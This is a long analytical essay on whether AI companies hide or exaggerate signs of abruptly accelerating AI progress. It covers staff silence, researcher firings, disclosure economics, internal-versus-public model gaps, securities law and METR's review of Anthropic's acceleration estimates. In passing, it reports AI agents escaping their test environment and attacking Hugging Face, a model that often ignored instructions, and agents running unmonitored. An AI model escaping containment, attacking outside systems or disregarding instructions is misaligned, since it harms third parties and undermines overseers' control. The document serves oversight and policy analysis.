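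*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. But the question covered any concern about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who didn't challenge an inflated sales claim would count. The survey also covered a much wider group than the few people who see a frontier model's first test results. It makes the reputational motive plausible, but doesn't show how often that motive suppresses a warning of abrupt change.

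AIWI has also collected 16 cases in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. In one, from April 2025, they said that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, although earlier testing had revealed dangerous capabilities two months in. If so, testing would now end before such capabilities were found, and staff would have no warning to report. In another, OpenAI's security team reportedly used a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and email to work out who could have leaked information to the press. AIWI drew on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts.

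The most contested case began on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside auditor of the incident.

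OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company also said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, access she had been given for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove.

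In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied wrongdoing and said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell whether the firings were justified. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing all three, an employee who doesn't know which contacts with an auditor are allowed will avoid some that are allowed.

The letter also says that staff could disagree openly and raise safety concerns until the firings, which is evidence that they do not always stay silent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) reports that in September, Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he could say so. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite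 researchers who clash with executives in public and whose scarcity makes companies reluctant to punish them. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns.

So the conformity models fit these researchers' opinions badly. Unpublished measurements are different, because an employee who can say publicly that progress is frighteningly fast usually can't publish the scores that would let anyone check.

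### The accounts of November 2026

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report is based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Multiple employees of frontier companies also said that executives had become out of touch with how serious the risks were, and those with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit first.

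OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It also said that it might slow down or hold back, even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen sources are too many to dismiss as one person's grievance, but they can't show how common the view is, since worried employees have more reason to call a reporter. "Out of touch" could mean several things. The executives may not have received the staff's evidence, or may have received it and not believed it. They may also accept the staff's estimate of the probability of disaster but set a higher threshold for acting on it, as the decision rule predicts for someone who bears more of F and less of M. Complete ignorance is unlikely, since Altman had just publicly praised his chief scientist's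 proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Gary Marcus (2026) favoured an explanation based on interests, and pointed to chief executives' "enormous financial conflicts of interest". Marcus has criticised language models for years and has little reason to flatter their makers, but he took the employees' fears seriously.

### Reasons to exaggerate

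A company can also gain by exaggerating what its models can do. Investors pay for expected capability, and calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful. Ambitious researchers want to work on the most advanced systems. Alarm can lead to strict rules that a large developer can afford to follow but a small rival can't. On this view, an AI company's warnings are a form of advertising, and outsiders should discount them.

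The decision rule subtracts such gains from F. If a company loses 1 from a false alarm but gains 0.9 in publicity and investment, F falls to 0.1. With M = 1, the bar is then 9%, the same as the public's, because the two distortions happen to cancel. If the gain exceeds the loss, the company benefits from declaring at any probability. But a formal declaration triggers safeguards, unlike a boast in an interview, so the same company can easily boast too early and declare too late.

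There is some evidence that AI companies exaggerate their systems' capabilities. In the Movchan survey, nearly a quarter of workers said their company overstated what its AI could do. AIWI lists an anonymous allegation that Meta submitted a specially tuned model to benchmarks instead of the public version. As for motives, an unnamed OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Other sources said the companies now see some regulation as inevitable and are trying to shape it in their favour.

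None of this shows that the warnings are false, and the sceptics have a hard case to make about capability. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and a company can't produce such a proof by marketing. Claims about danger are harder to check, because a proof doesn't show whether the model would obey its developers.

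*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing Anthropic made as it prepared to sell shares, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot". If talk of danger were mainly a way to raise money, Anthropic should have stressed it there. The company did not play down capability, since the core of its business plan was AI that helps to build better AI. Anthropic seems to adjust its message to its audience, so neither "it's all hype" nor "they're hiding everything" describes its behavior very well.

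Actions that go against a company's interests are also some evidence of its motives. Anthropic's August report disclosed, among other lapses, that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. A company that only wanted to look powerful would gain little from admitting that. Mowshowitz noted that much of the disclosure was voluntary, though this is reassuring only if Anthropic did not leave out the worst. OpenAI's cancelled release of a model called Astra 6.1 is weaker evidence, because the company found that the model often ignored instructions, which would also make it hard to sell.

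### Telling exaggeration from suppression

The most direct check is for outsiders to test the same model. Suppose a company reports a time horizon of 40 hours. If independent testers find 20, the company may have exaggerated, and if they find 80, it may have understated the result. The testers need to elicit the model's capabilities as well as the company did, or an accurate figure will look inflated.

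There is no comparable score for danger, so it helps to compare what a company tells investors, regulators and its own staff about the same model in the same month. A company is suppressing a warning if it reassures regulators while its analysts privately put the chance of an abrupt change at 30%, and it is exaggerating if its executives call the change imminent while those analysts put the chance at 5%.

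A long record of claims can also reveal a bias. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, eight in a row would fall on the same side less than 1% of the time. But people also repeat honest mistakes, as Cotra did when she underestimated AI progress more than once. Dated internal estimates would distinguish honest mistakes from slanted reporting, because an honest mistake appears in the private figures as well as the public ones.

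## Competitive secrecy and the gap between internal and public models

Even if analysts report honestly and executives believe them, the company still decides what to tell outsiders. Economists have an old argument that this decision should hardly matter, because outsiders can work out what a silent company is hiding.

### Why silence should give a secret away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of the argument in 1981. Suppose the capability of a company's best model, x, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The company knows x, can prove it, and wants to look as capable as possible. If no company disclosed x, outsiders would assume the average, 0.5, so any company above 0.5 would gain by disclosing it. Outsiders would then realise that only companies in the lower half stay silent and assume 0.25 for those, so companies above 0.25 would disclose too.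 This continues until only a company at 0 has nothing to gain from disclosing.

Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that the argument fails when disclosure has a cost c, such as the value of what rivals learn. Let c be 0.2, meaning that disclosure hurts the company as much as looking 0.2 less capable. If companies below some level t stay silent, outsiders assume that a silent company is at t/2. A company exactly at t must find the two options equally good:

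t − c = t/2, so t = 2c = 0.4

A company that fears regulation wants to look less capable, so it stays silent when x is high. Outsiders then assume that a silent company is at (1 + t)/2, and the balance becomes

t + c = (1 + t)/2, so t = 1 − 2c = 0.6

Given the same cost, the company hides the lowest 40% of results from an audience it wants to impress and the highest 40% from an audience it wants to reassure. The hidden results would include an abrupt rise in capability only in the second case.

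Real companies face investors and regulators at once. Suppose that each unit of apparent capability gains a company 1 with investors but loses it 0.5 with regulators. With a net gain of 0.5 per unit, the company stays silent when its capability is below 0.8. If the loss with regulators rises to 0.6, it stays silent at every level. When the gain and loss nearly cancel, a modest disclosure cost is enough to keep everything secret.

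Observers also have to know that the company has something to disclose. Ronald Dye analysed what happens when they don't in a 1985 paper. Suppose disclosure is free, but outsiders think there is a 50% chance that the company has no new result, in which case their best guess is 0.5. A company that fears regulation can then hide any result above about 0.59, because outsiders can't tell whether it is concealing something or has nothing to report.

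### Dates of internal use and release

Anthropic staff began to use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The public first heard of the model 30 days later, on 26 March, when a data leak exposed a draft announcement (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic announced the model 12 days after that, but only selected customers could use it. The table compares these dates with those of other models for which at least some dates are public.

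| Model | Inside the company | Outside | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished in August 2022 | Released 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Mythos Preview | In use from 24 February 2026 | Limited release 7 April | 42 days |
| Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for general use | First model of the class in use from 24 February | Released by mid-June | Up to 16 weeks |
| Model 2, never released | In use by 15 July 2026 | Disclosed 14 August | At least 30 days |

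GPT-4 had the longest lag, at seven months, so companies were holding models back well before 2026. But progress was slower then. The time horizon measured by METR has historically doubled every 210 days on average, and recently every 3.6 months. At those rates, GPT-4's seven-month lag and the 16 weeks before Fable 5 each equal about one doubling.

Anthropic described Model 2 in its August risk report. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily to write software and generate training data, and that Anthropic considered it noticeably better than Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company called it one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release. The next public models of the class, Fable 5.1 and Mythos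 5.1, came out on 1 September, the date on their *System Card* (2026). Staff had started using Model 2 at least 48 days earlier.

Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. On Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, it led by 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic didn't train the model in the general skills a public product needs. Some of the 12.5-point gain may be noise, since the older Mythos Preview also scored higher than Mythos 5, at 54.8%. Still, the gap may be widest in AI research, where outsiders would most like to know about it.

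Safeguards can also widen the gap in a single field. Anthropic explains that Fable 5's filters pass the cybersecurity tasks they detect to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on them. Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model, scores far higher. Someone who tested only the public version would conclude that cybersecurity capability had stopped rising.

### A lag that changes

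Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* compares Anthropic's best internal and public models day by day, using the dated snapshots in METR's November assessment. From late February to late September, the internal models led by an average of about 5 AECI points. At Mowshowitz's rate of 1.5 points a month, this is a little over three months of progress. The snapshots date each model from when most employees could use it, so the lead would be longer if counted from when the first few users had access.

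The lead shrinks whenever the company releases a model and grows again when staff get the next one. A constant lag merely delays what the public sees. A changing lag also distorts the apparent speed:

public pace = internal pace × (1 − g)

Here g is the number of months by which the lag between internal and public models grows each month. Suppose a company has been gaining 1.5 index points a month and doubles its pace to 3. If it also lets the lag grow by half a month every month (g = 0.5), the public still sees a gain of 1.5 points a month. After six months, the company has gained 18 points and the public has seen 9. Even an analyst who tested every public model perfectly would miss the change of pace.

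Outsiders can also make the opposite error and see an acceleration that isn't there. If progress inside the company stays at 1.5 points a month but the lag before public release shrinks by half a month every month, the pace of public progress rises to 2.25 points a month. Outsiders can correct both errors if they know when staff began to use each model.

### Mathematics from unreleased models

The public has also learned about internal models from what they produce. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and Mills reports that an unreleased model helped generate them. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with an unreleased research version of Claude.

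The proof took about six weeks and runs to some 17 million lines of code, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). The code is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and members of the Lean community confirmed that it passes. About a month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao publicly guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together around 2050. If the six weeks ended with the announcement, Alpöge and Claude were already working on the proof when Tao made his guess.

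Proofs come close to the kind of disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom had in mind, because anyone can verify them and they don't reveal how the developer trained the model. But a company chooses which proofs to publish and when. Outsiders can learn little about the model's reliability from a list of solved problems unless they know how many attempts failed, and they can't tell from a few spectacular results how fast it is improving.

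People outside the companies make long-term plans based on the evidence they have. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs between 17 September and 8 October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Almost all replied before OpenAI's October release, and the survey closed six weeks before the Riemann proof. They were therefore reacting to earlier results, such as the ten AI-generated advances OpenAI announced in August.

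The survey's organisers call it an "informal temperature check". It spread through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may be overrepresented, and it can't show how many mathematicians will leave. But many respondents were already reconsidering their careers while an AI company held results that would have mattered to their decisions. One respondent thought it "nearly impossible to make any accurate prediction" about the field's next few years.

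### Reasons to keep the best model inside

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. Releasing a model takes effort away from building the next one, because a public model needs filters against misuse, a user interface, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal work, and training for tasks such as designing slides. If each release threatens more jobs, it may also provoke the public and the government. The income from today's models looks small compared with what a company might earn by reaching superintelligence first.

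*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying in September that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said the model had let his team move some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was also promoting a product, but his statement suggests that a company can gain from delaying a release even if the model is ready to sell.

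Competition also pushes companies to release their best models. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers weak by the company's own standards and attributes partly to unpopular public models at a time when Astra was impressive. A company that keeps its best model internal may lose customers, and with them the revenue to fund its next training run. This pressure may limit how far the gap between internal and public models widens while rivals keep releasing good models, though it would be weaker for a company with a large lead.

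Patel would forbid companies from using a model to build its successor until the model has been publicly available for at least 90 days. He argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use in developing the next generation of AI. This argument is persuasive if the danger is that the model might disobey its developers. It is weaker if the danger is misuse, because a company can restrict and monitor its own staff far more easily than millions of strangers, some of whom will try to get help with a weapon.

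### What transparency scores measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led from Stanford, grades AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, covers 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 to 40, according to Foxxe Labs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026). IBM scored 95, and Midjourney, which makes image generators, came last with 14. AIgazine reports that companies disclosed less than before about how they train models, how they control risks, and who depends on their models economically.

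Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. The new companies can't account for the whole fall, because even if all four had scored 14, the other nine would have averaged about 52, six points below the earlier figure. The stricter indicators might explain those six points, so the scores alone don't establish that companies became more secretive.

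Companies have disclosed more in some areas since that edition. Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports that cover internal models, and in August it disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. OpenAI has published how much its researchers use AI agents. These facts are more useful for detecting an abrupt change than most details of training data would be. Companies seem to have become more open about AI's part in their research while remaining secretive about their methods.

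### The case for secrecy

Some of this secrecy protects the public. Anthropic says it redacts its risk reports to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. A description of how a model breaks into a system could help attackers before anyone has fixed the flaw. In the draft that leaked in March, Anthropic said it wanted to share what it learned about Mythos with cyber defenders so they could prepare. A delay that gives defenders a head start is useful, though it leaves everyone else uninformed.

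Commercial secrets can matter for safety too. If a company publishes a training method that doubles the pace of progress, its rivals may double their pace as well, leaving everyone less time to prepare. METR's redacted assessment reflects the same worry about helping other developers. Secrecy may also keep a method from developers with weaker safeguards. But a company has the same commercial reason to hide a method whether or not its release would be dangerous, so outsiders can't infer danger from a redaction.

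Publishing a result can help a rival even if the method stays secret. A company that sees a competitor's score jump learns that a better method exists and is worth looking for, which may save it months of work on the wrong idea. But revealing the result harms the discoverer much less than publishing the method would, and the harm shrinks once the model is on sale and anyone can test it.

### Facts that reveal little about methods

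The date a company began using a model internally is probably the least risky fact for it to release. It doesn't reveal how the company trained the model, and Anthropic has already published one for Mythos Preview. Announcing the date immediately might reveal a company's release plans, but publishing it a month later would still let analysts measure the lag between internal use and public release and correct their estimates of the pace of progress.

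Publishing index scores would be somewhat riskier, because rivals would learn how far behind they are and might race harder. It would also let outsiders see a level jump in an unreleased model. Anthropic judged the competitive risk acceptable for Model 2 in August. Regular publication would be more useful than occasional disclosure, since a company that chooses when to publish can leave out the quarter in which something unusual happened.

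The share of research done by AI reveals even less about methods, but it is harder to define. Liberty reports OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August. This measures how long agents work, not how much they achieve, so it could double if researchers gave agents extra tasks that were useless. The share of code written by AI has a ceiling, like a saturated benchmark. A company that goes from 90% to 99% may have changed a great deal, or may only have automated routine edits.

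An estimate of how much AI speeds up research would be closer to what outsiders need. In August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but that it didn't yet believe the pace had doubled. Such estimates require judgement, so a company should publish its method and keep it fixed. It could share details that would help rivals or attackers with outside reviewers in confidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for instance, drew on a private version of the August report.

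Choosing facts that cost less to disclose shrinks the hidden range in Verrecchia's model but doesn't eliminate it. If the cost of disclosure falls from 0.2 to 0.05, a company that fears regulation will withhold only results above 0.9, instead of those above 0.6. A duty to report matters most for results above 0.9, where voluntary disclosure fails and an abrupt change is most likely to appear.

### Duties of a listed company

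A stock-market listing creates duties of this kind, although their purpose is to protect investors. Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a prospectus, and investors can sue if a material statement in it is false or misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts consider both its probability and the likely size of its effect. After listing, the company must file annual and interim reports and promptly disclose certain events, such as a serious cyberattack or a change of chief executive.

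US securities law doesn't generally require companies to disclose all material information immediately. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence doesn't violate the main anti-fraud rule's ban on misleading statements, although a half-truth can. So a listed company could often say nothing about an internal model. But if it said that AI had barely accelerated its research while its own data showed that the pace had doubled, investors could sue.

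Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed in November 2026, requires companies to disclose material information promptly. It allows a delay if the company can keep the matter confidential and disclosure would damage its legitimate business aims. That exception could easily cover a new training method. Regulation FD, a US securities rule, requires a company that gives material information to favoured investors to give it to the public too. Sharing data with an evaluator who has agreed to keep it confidential doesn't trigger that rule.

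Investors' concerns can differ from the public's. Doubling research speed would probably be material to investors, since it could change the company's future income. A danger to the public is material to them mainly if it could lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

Financial reports also arrive late. Anthropic's prospectus became public 26 days after the third quarter ended, without full results for that quarter. Some people accused the company of hiding them, but Mowshowitz thought it couldn't have prepared them to the required standard in time. A quarterly report published a month after the quarter ends describes events that are one to four months old. At the recent pace, the time horizon can more than double in four months.

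Fear of lawsuits may make disclosures longer but less informative. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Listing every danger in general terms protects a company legally, but if it gives a precise estimate of how fast its research is accelerating, investors could sue if the estimate turns out wrong. Going public could therefore discourage the voluntary reports that outsiders have found most useful.

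Share sales can also affect the timing of news, because US rules restrict what a company may say publicly while it prepares an offering. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) reports that Alpöge messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a Sunday night to ask about announcing the proof. The company's shares began trading that Thursday, and Alpöge published on the Friday. He called the timing "horrible" but said he couldn't bear to wait. For at least five days, Anthropic's staff knew of a major advance that was unknown to the public, including the buyers of its shares, though the sequence doesn't prove that the offering delayed the announcement.

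## A warning traced from inside a company to the public

Dated documents show how, during 2026, a warning that AI might have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic went from the company's internal data to the public. Anthropic's own policy treats such a doubling as a capability threshold. In February and again in August, Anthropic assessed whether it had happened, and METR reviewed both assessments. Comparing the two organizations' accounts shows where the warning was delayed.

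### The threshold

The definition comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. Cotra quotes the policy's name for the threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and splits the definition into two parts, pace and cause. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI helped much, and when AI's automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, is a plausible cause of the speed-up.

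Two features of this wording make the threshold easier to cross. Anthropic can "expect" a doubling as well as observe one, so it doesn't have to wait for a full year of fast progress. The cause also needs only to be plausible. The baseline makes the threshold harder to cross, because it is the fastest sustained pace rather than the average. Suppose an index rose 12 points one year and 16 the next, before AI helped much. Twice the average pace would be 28 points a year, but Anthropic's threshold would be 32.

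METR calls this an early warning threshold. Crossing it doesn't mean a catastrophe is close, so a company can meet the definition and still truthfully describe its current risks as low.

### A survey of sixteen people

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research "very low" on the grounds that the company's best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do the job of an entry-level researcher there. Anthropic's tests could barely support that claim any more. The model had reached or nearly reached the ceiling on most tasks in one internal suite. On another, it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out such ability.

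Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey asking 16 technical staff whether better tooling could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none thought this more likely than not. The company also tracked the pace of progress directly by estimating how much more computing power the previous model would have needed to match the new one. Its best estimate was that progress had been "relatively steady" for about a year, though it had low confidence in this.

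METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), begun on 6 March and published in May, found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have got the same reassuring result as if they had all put it at zero. Staff also learned from the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one table had questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

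Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But checking only the worrying answers biases the count even if everybody is honest. For example, if 4 of the 16 really think the model is close, 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misread the question, the first count shows six worried people, three of them by mistake. Follow-up corrects those three mistakes, but the final count is three instead of four because nobody checks the answer of the worried person who chose the reassuring option by mistake.

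One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A record of public use is a reasonable way to clear a released model, but an internal model has no such record.

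METR also pointed out that Anthropic had looked for the wrong thing, because a model that can't replace researchers may still speed them up. Progress could accelerate greatly without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. The speed-up METR described in November came mainly from AI helping people, the possibility METR had raised earlier.

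The review was already out of date when it appeared. Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos Preview on 24 February, ten days before METR began work, and the review explicitly excluded that model. Under the terms of the pilot, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it did not do so or redact anything.

### Public clues in June and July

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* disclosed that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years. The company called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" but said it did indicate an acceleration.

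In a note published on 8 July, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much coding agents had increased researchers' output (Kwa, 2026). Kwa assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed.

Even if Kwa was right, doubling researchers' output doesn't double the pace of progress. Cotra explains that a model's capability depends on both the computing power used to train it and how efficiently the training methods use that power. Suppose capability has been growing by 3 units a year, of which 1.2 come from more computing power and 1.8 from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, doubling the total to 6 requires 4.8 units from better methods, or 2.7 times as much as before.

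Better methods, in turn, require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally:

pace of better methods ∝ √(labour × experiment computing)

If computing power for experiments stays fixed, improving methods 2.7 times as fast takes 2.7², or about 7, times as much labour. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 if researchers find the easiest improvements first. By the same calculation, researchers who are twice as productive would improve methods 1.4 times as fast and raise the overall pace by only about 25%. A reader who accepted Kwa's lower bound in July would have seen a real acceleration, but would not have known that Anthropic was near its threshold.

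### Two versions of the August estimate

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public wording with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

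Anthropic was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from other figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

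METR's later estimate for October was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which gives a rough idea of how uncertain such a figure is. If Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 has a similar error, there is about a 46% chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower the chance, perhaps to a third. In the earlier example of the decision rule, a company would keep quiet at either probability, although the public would want it to speak.

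The missing sentence may have mattered to people forecasting AI progress. On 16 August, two days after the report came out, Daniel Kokotajlo forecast a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, brought their dates forward in November because of METR's findings. By then they had more evidence than one sentence could have given them, so an honest "roughly two" in August might have led to a smaller change.

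On 5 November METR published its review of the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The review came out 113 days after 15 July, long enough for the time horizon to double about once at the pace METR reported later that month.

### METR's eleven weeks inside

METR based that review on a much larger investigation, published the same day, of whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR data on training runs, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR's team was equivalent to 2.5 full-time people, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR did not ask to use the unreleased models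 and was not given access to them.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to models and free usage. METR therefore had no fee to lose by embarrassing Anthropic, but it depended on the company's goodwill for future access.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Of the evidence behind this estimate, readers can examine only the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. Its scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

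The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. When METR varied its methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This illustrates Lewis's objection about scales, since the choice of scale can move Anthropic from barely accelerating to far past its threshold.

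METR named two possible errors that would make its estimate too high. Anthropic may have trained its recent models in ways that suit the benchmarks, and its progress before late 2025 was rather slow, which makes any later pace look faster by comparison. The slow start also matters for the policy, which compares the new pace with the fastest sustained earlier one. If that earlier pace was 20% above the average for METR's baseline period, a ratio of 1.9 drops to about 1.6.

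### What the unreleased models added

Someone who studied only Anthropic's public models could reasonably have concluded that capabilities jumped once when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in the pace of improvement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered that reading valid but doubted it. The internal models made it much harder to defend, and adding the newest one raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

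To see why later models help so much, suppose the index had been gaining 15 points a year until October 2025. The table compares three things that might have happened next.

| Points gained since October 2025 | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6-point jump in February, then the old pace | 13.5 | 21.0 |
| 6-point jump in February, then 1.63 times the old pace | 15.1 | 27.3 |
| No jump, 1.9 times the old pace from the start | 14.3 | 28.5 |

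After six months, the three are within 2 points of one another, too close to tell apart with noisy scores. After twelve months, the jump alone is more than 6 points behind. In 2026, outsiders had to wait for models that METR could already see.

After a year, however, the two faster histories are still almost equal. The factor of 1.63 comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), in which the LessWrong user dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's graph and found that a jump plus a moderately steeper slope also fit it quite well. On that reading, the current pace is well below double the old rate. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold may then depend on whether the jump counts as part of the pace, since a year that includes it averages 1.8 times the old rate.

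### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR confidently ruled out the main alternative explanation that the policy mentions, faster growth in training computation. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

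Much of AI's contribution seems to come from making experiments easier to try. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more of them. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff reported working about 12 times as fast on average with the best internal model. METR gave these votes little weight. The average is close to the tenfold uplift that Cotra derived from the doubling, but both numbers are so rough that the match only weakly supports either. According to EconoTimes, METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major training tasks on their own.

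If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for the guessed 80% of the speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale, AI alone has sped progress up by 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure. A strict reader of the policy could therefore say that AI has not yet doubled the pace of progress. But the definition, as Cotra summarises it, seems to require only that the overall pace has doubled and that AI is plausibly the reason. If most of the speed-up comes from AI and none of it from faster growth in training computation, that condition looks satisfied.

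### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR could still disclose that a redaction existed and whether it mattered to a conclusion, so it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It noted, however, that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

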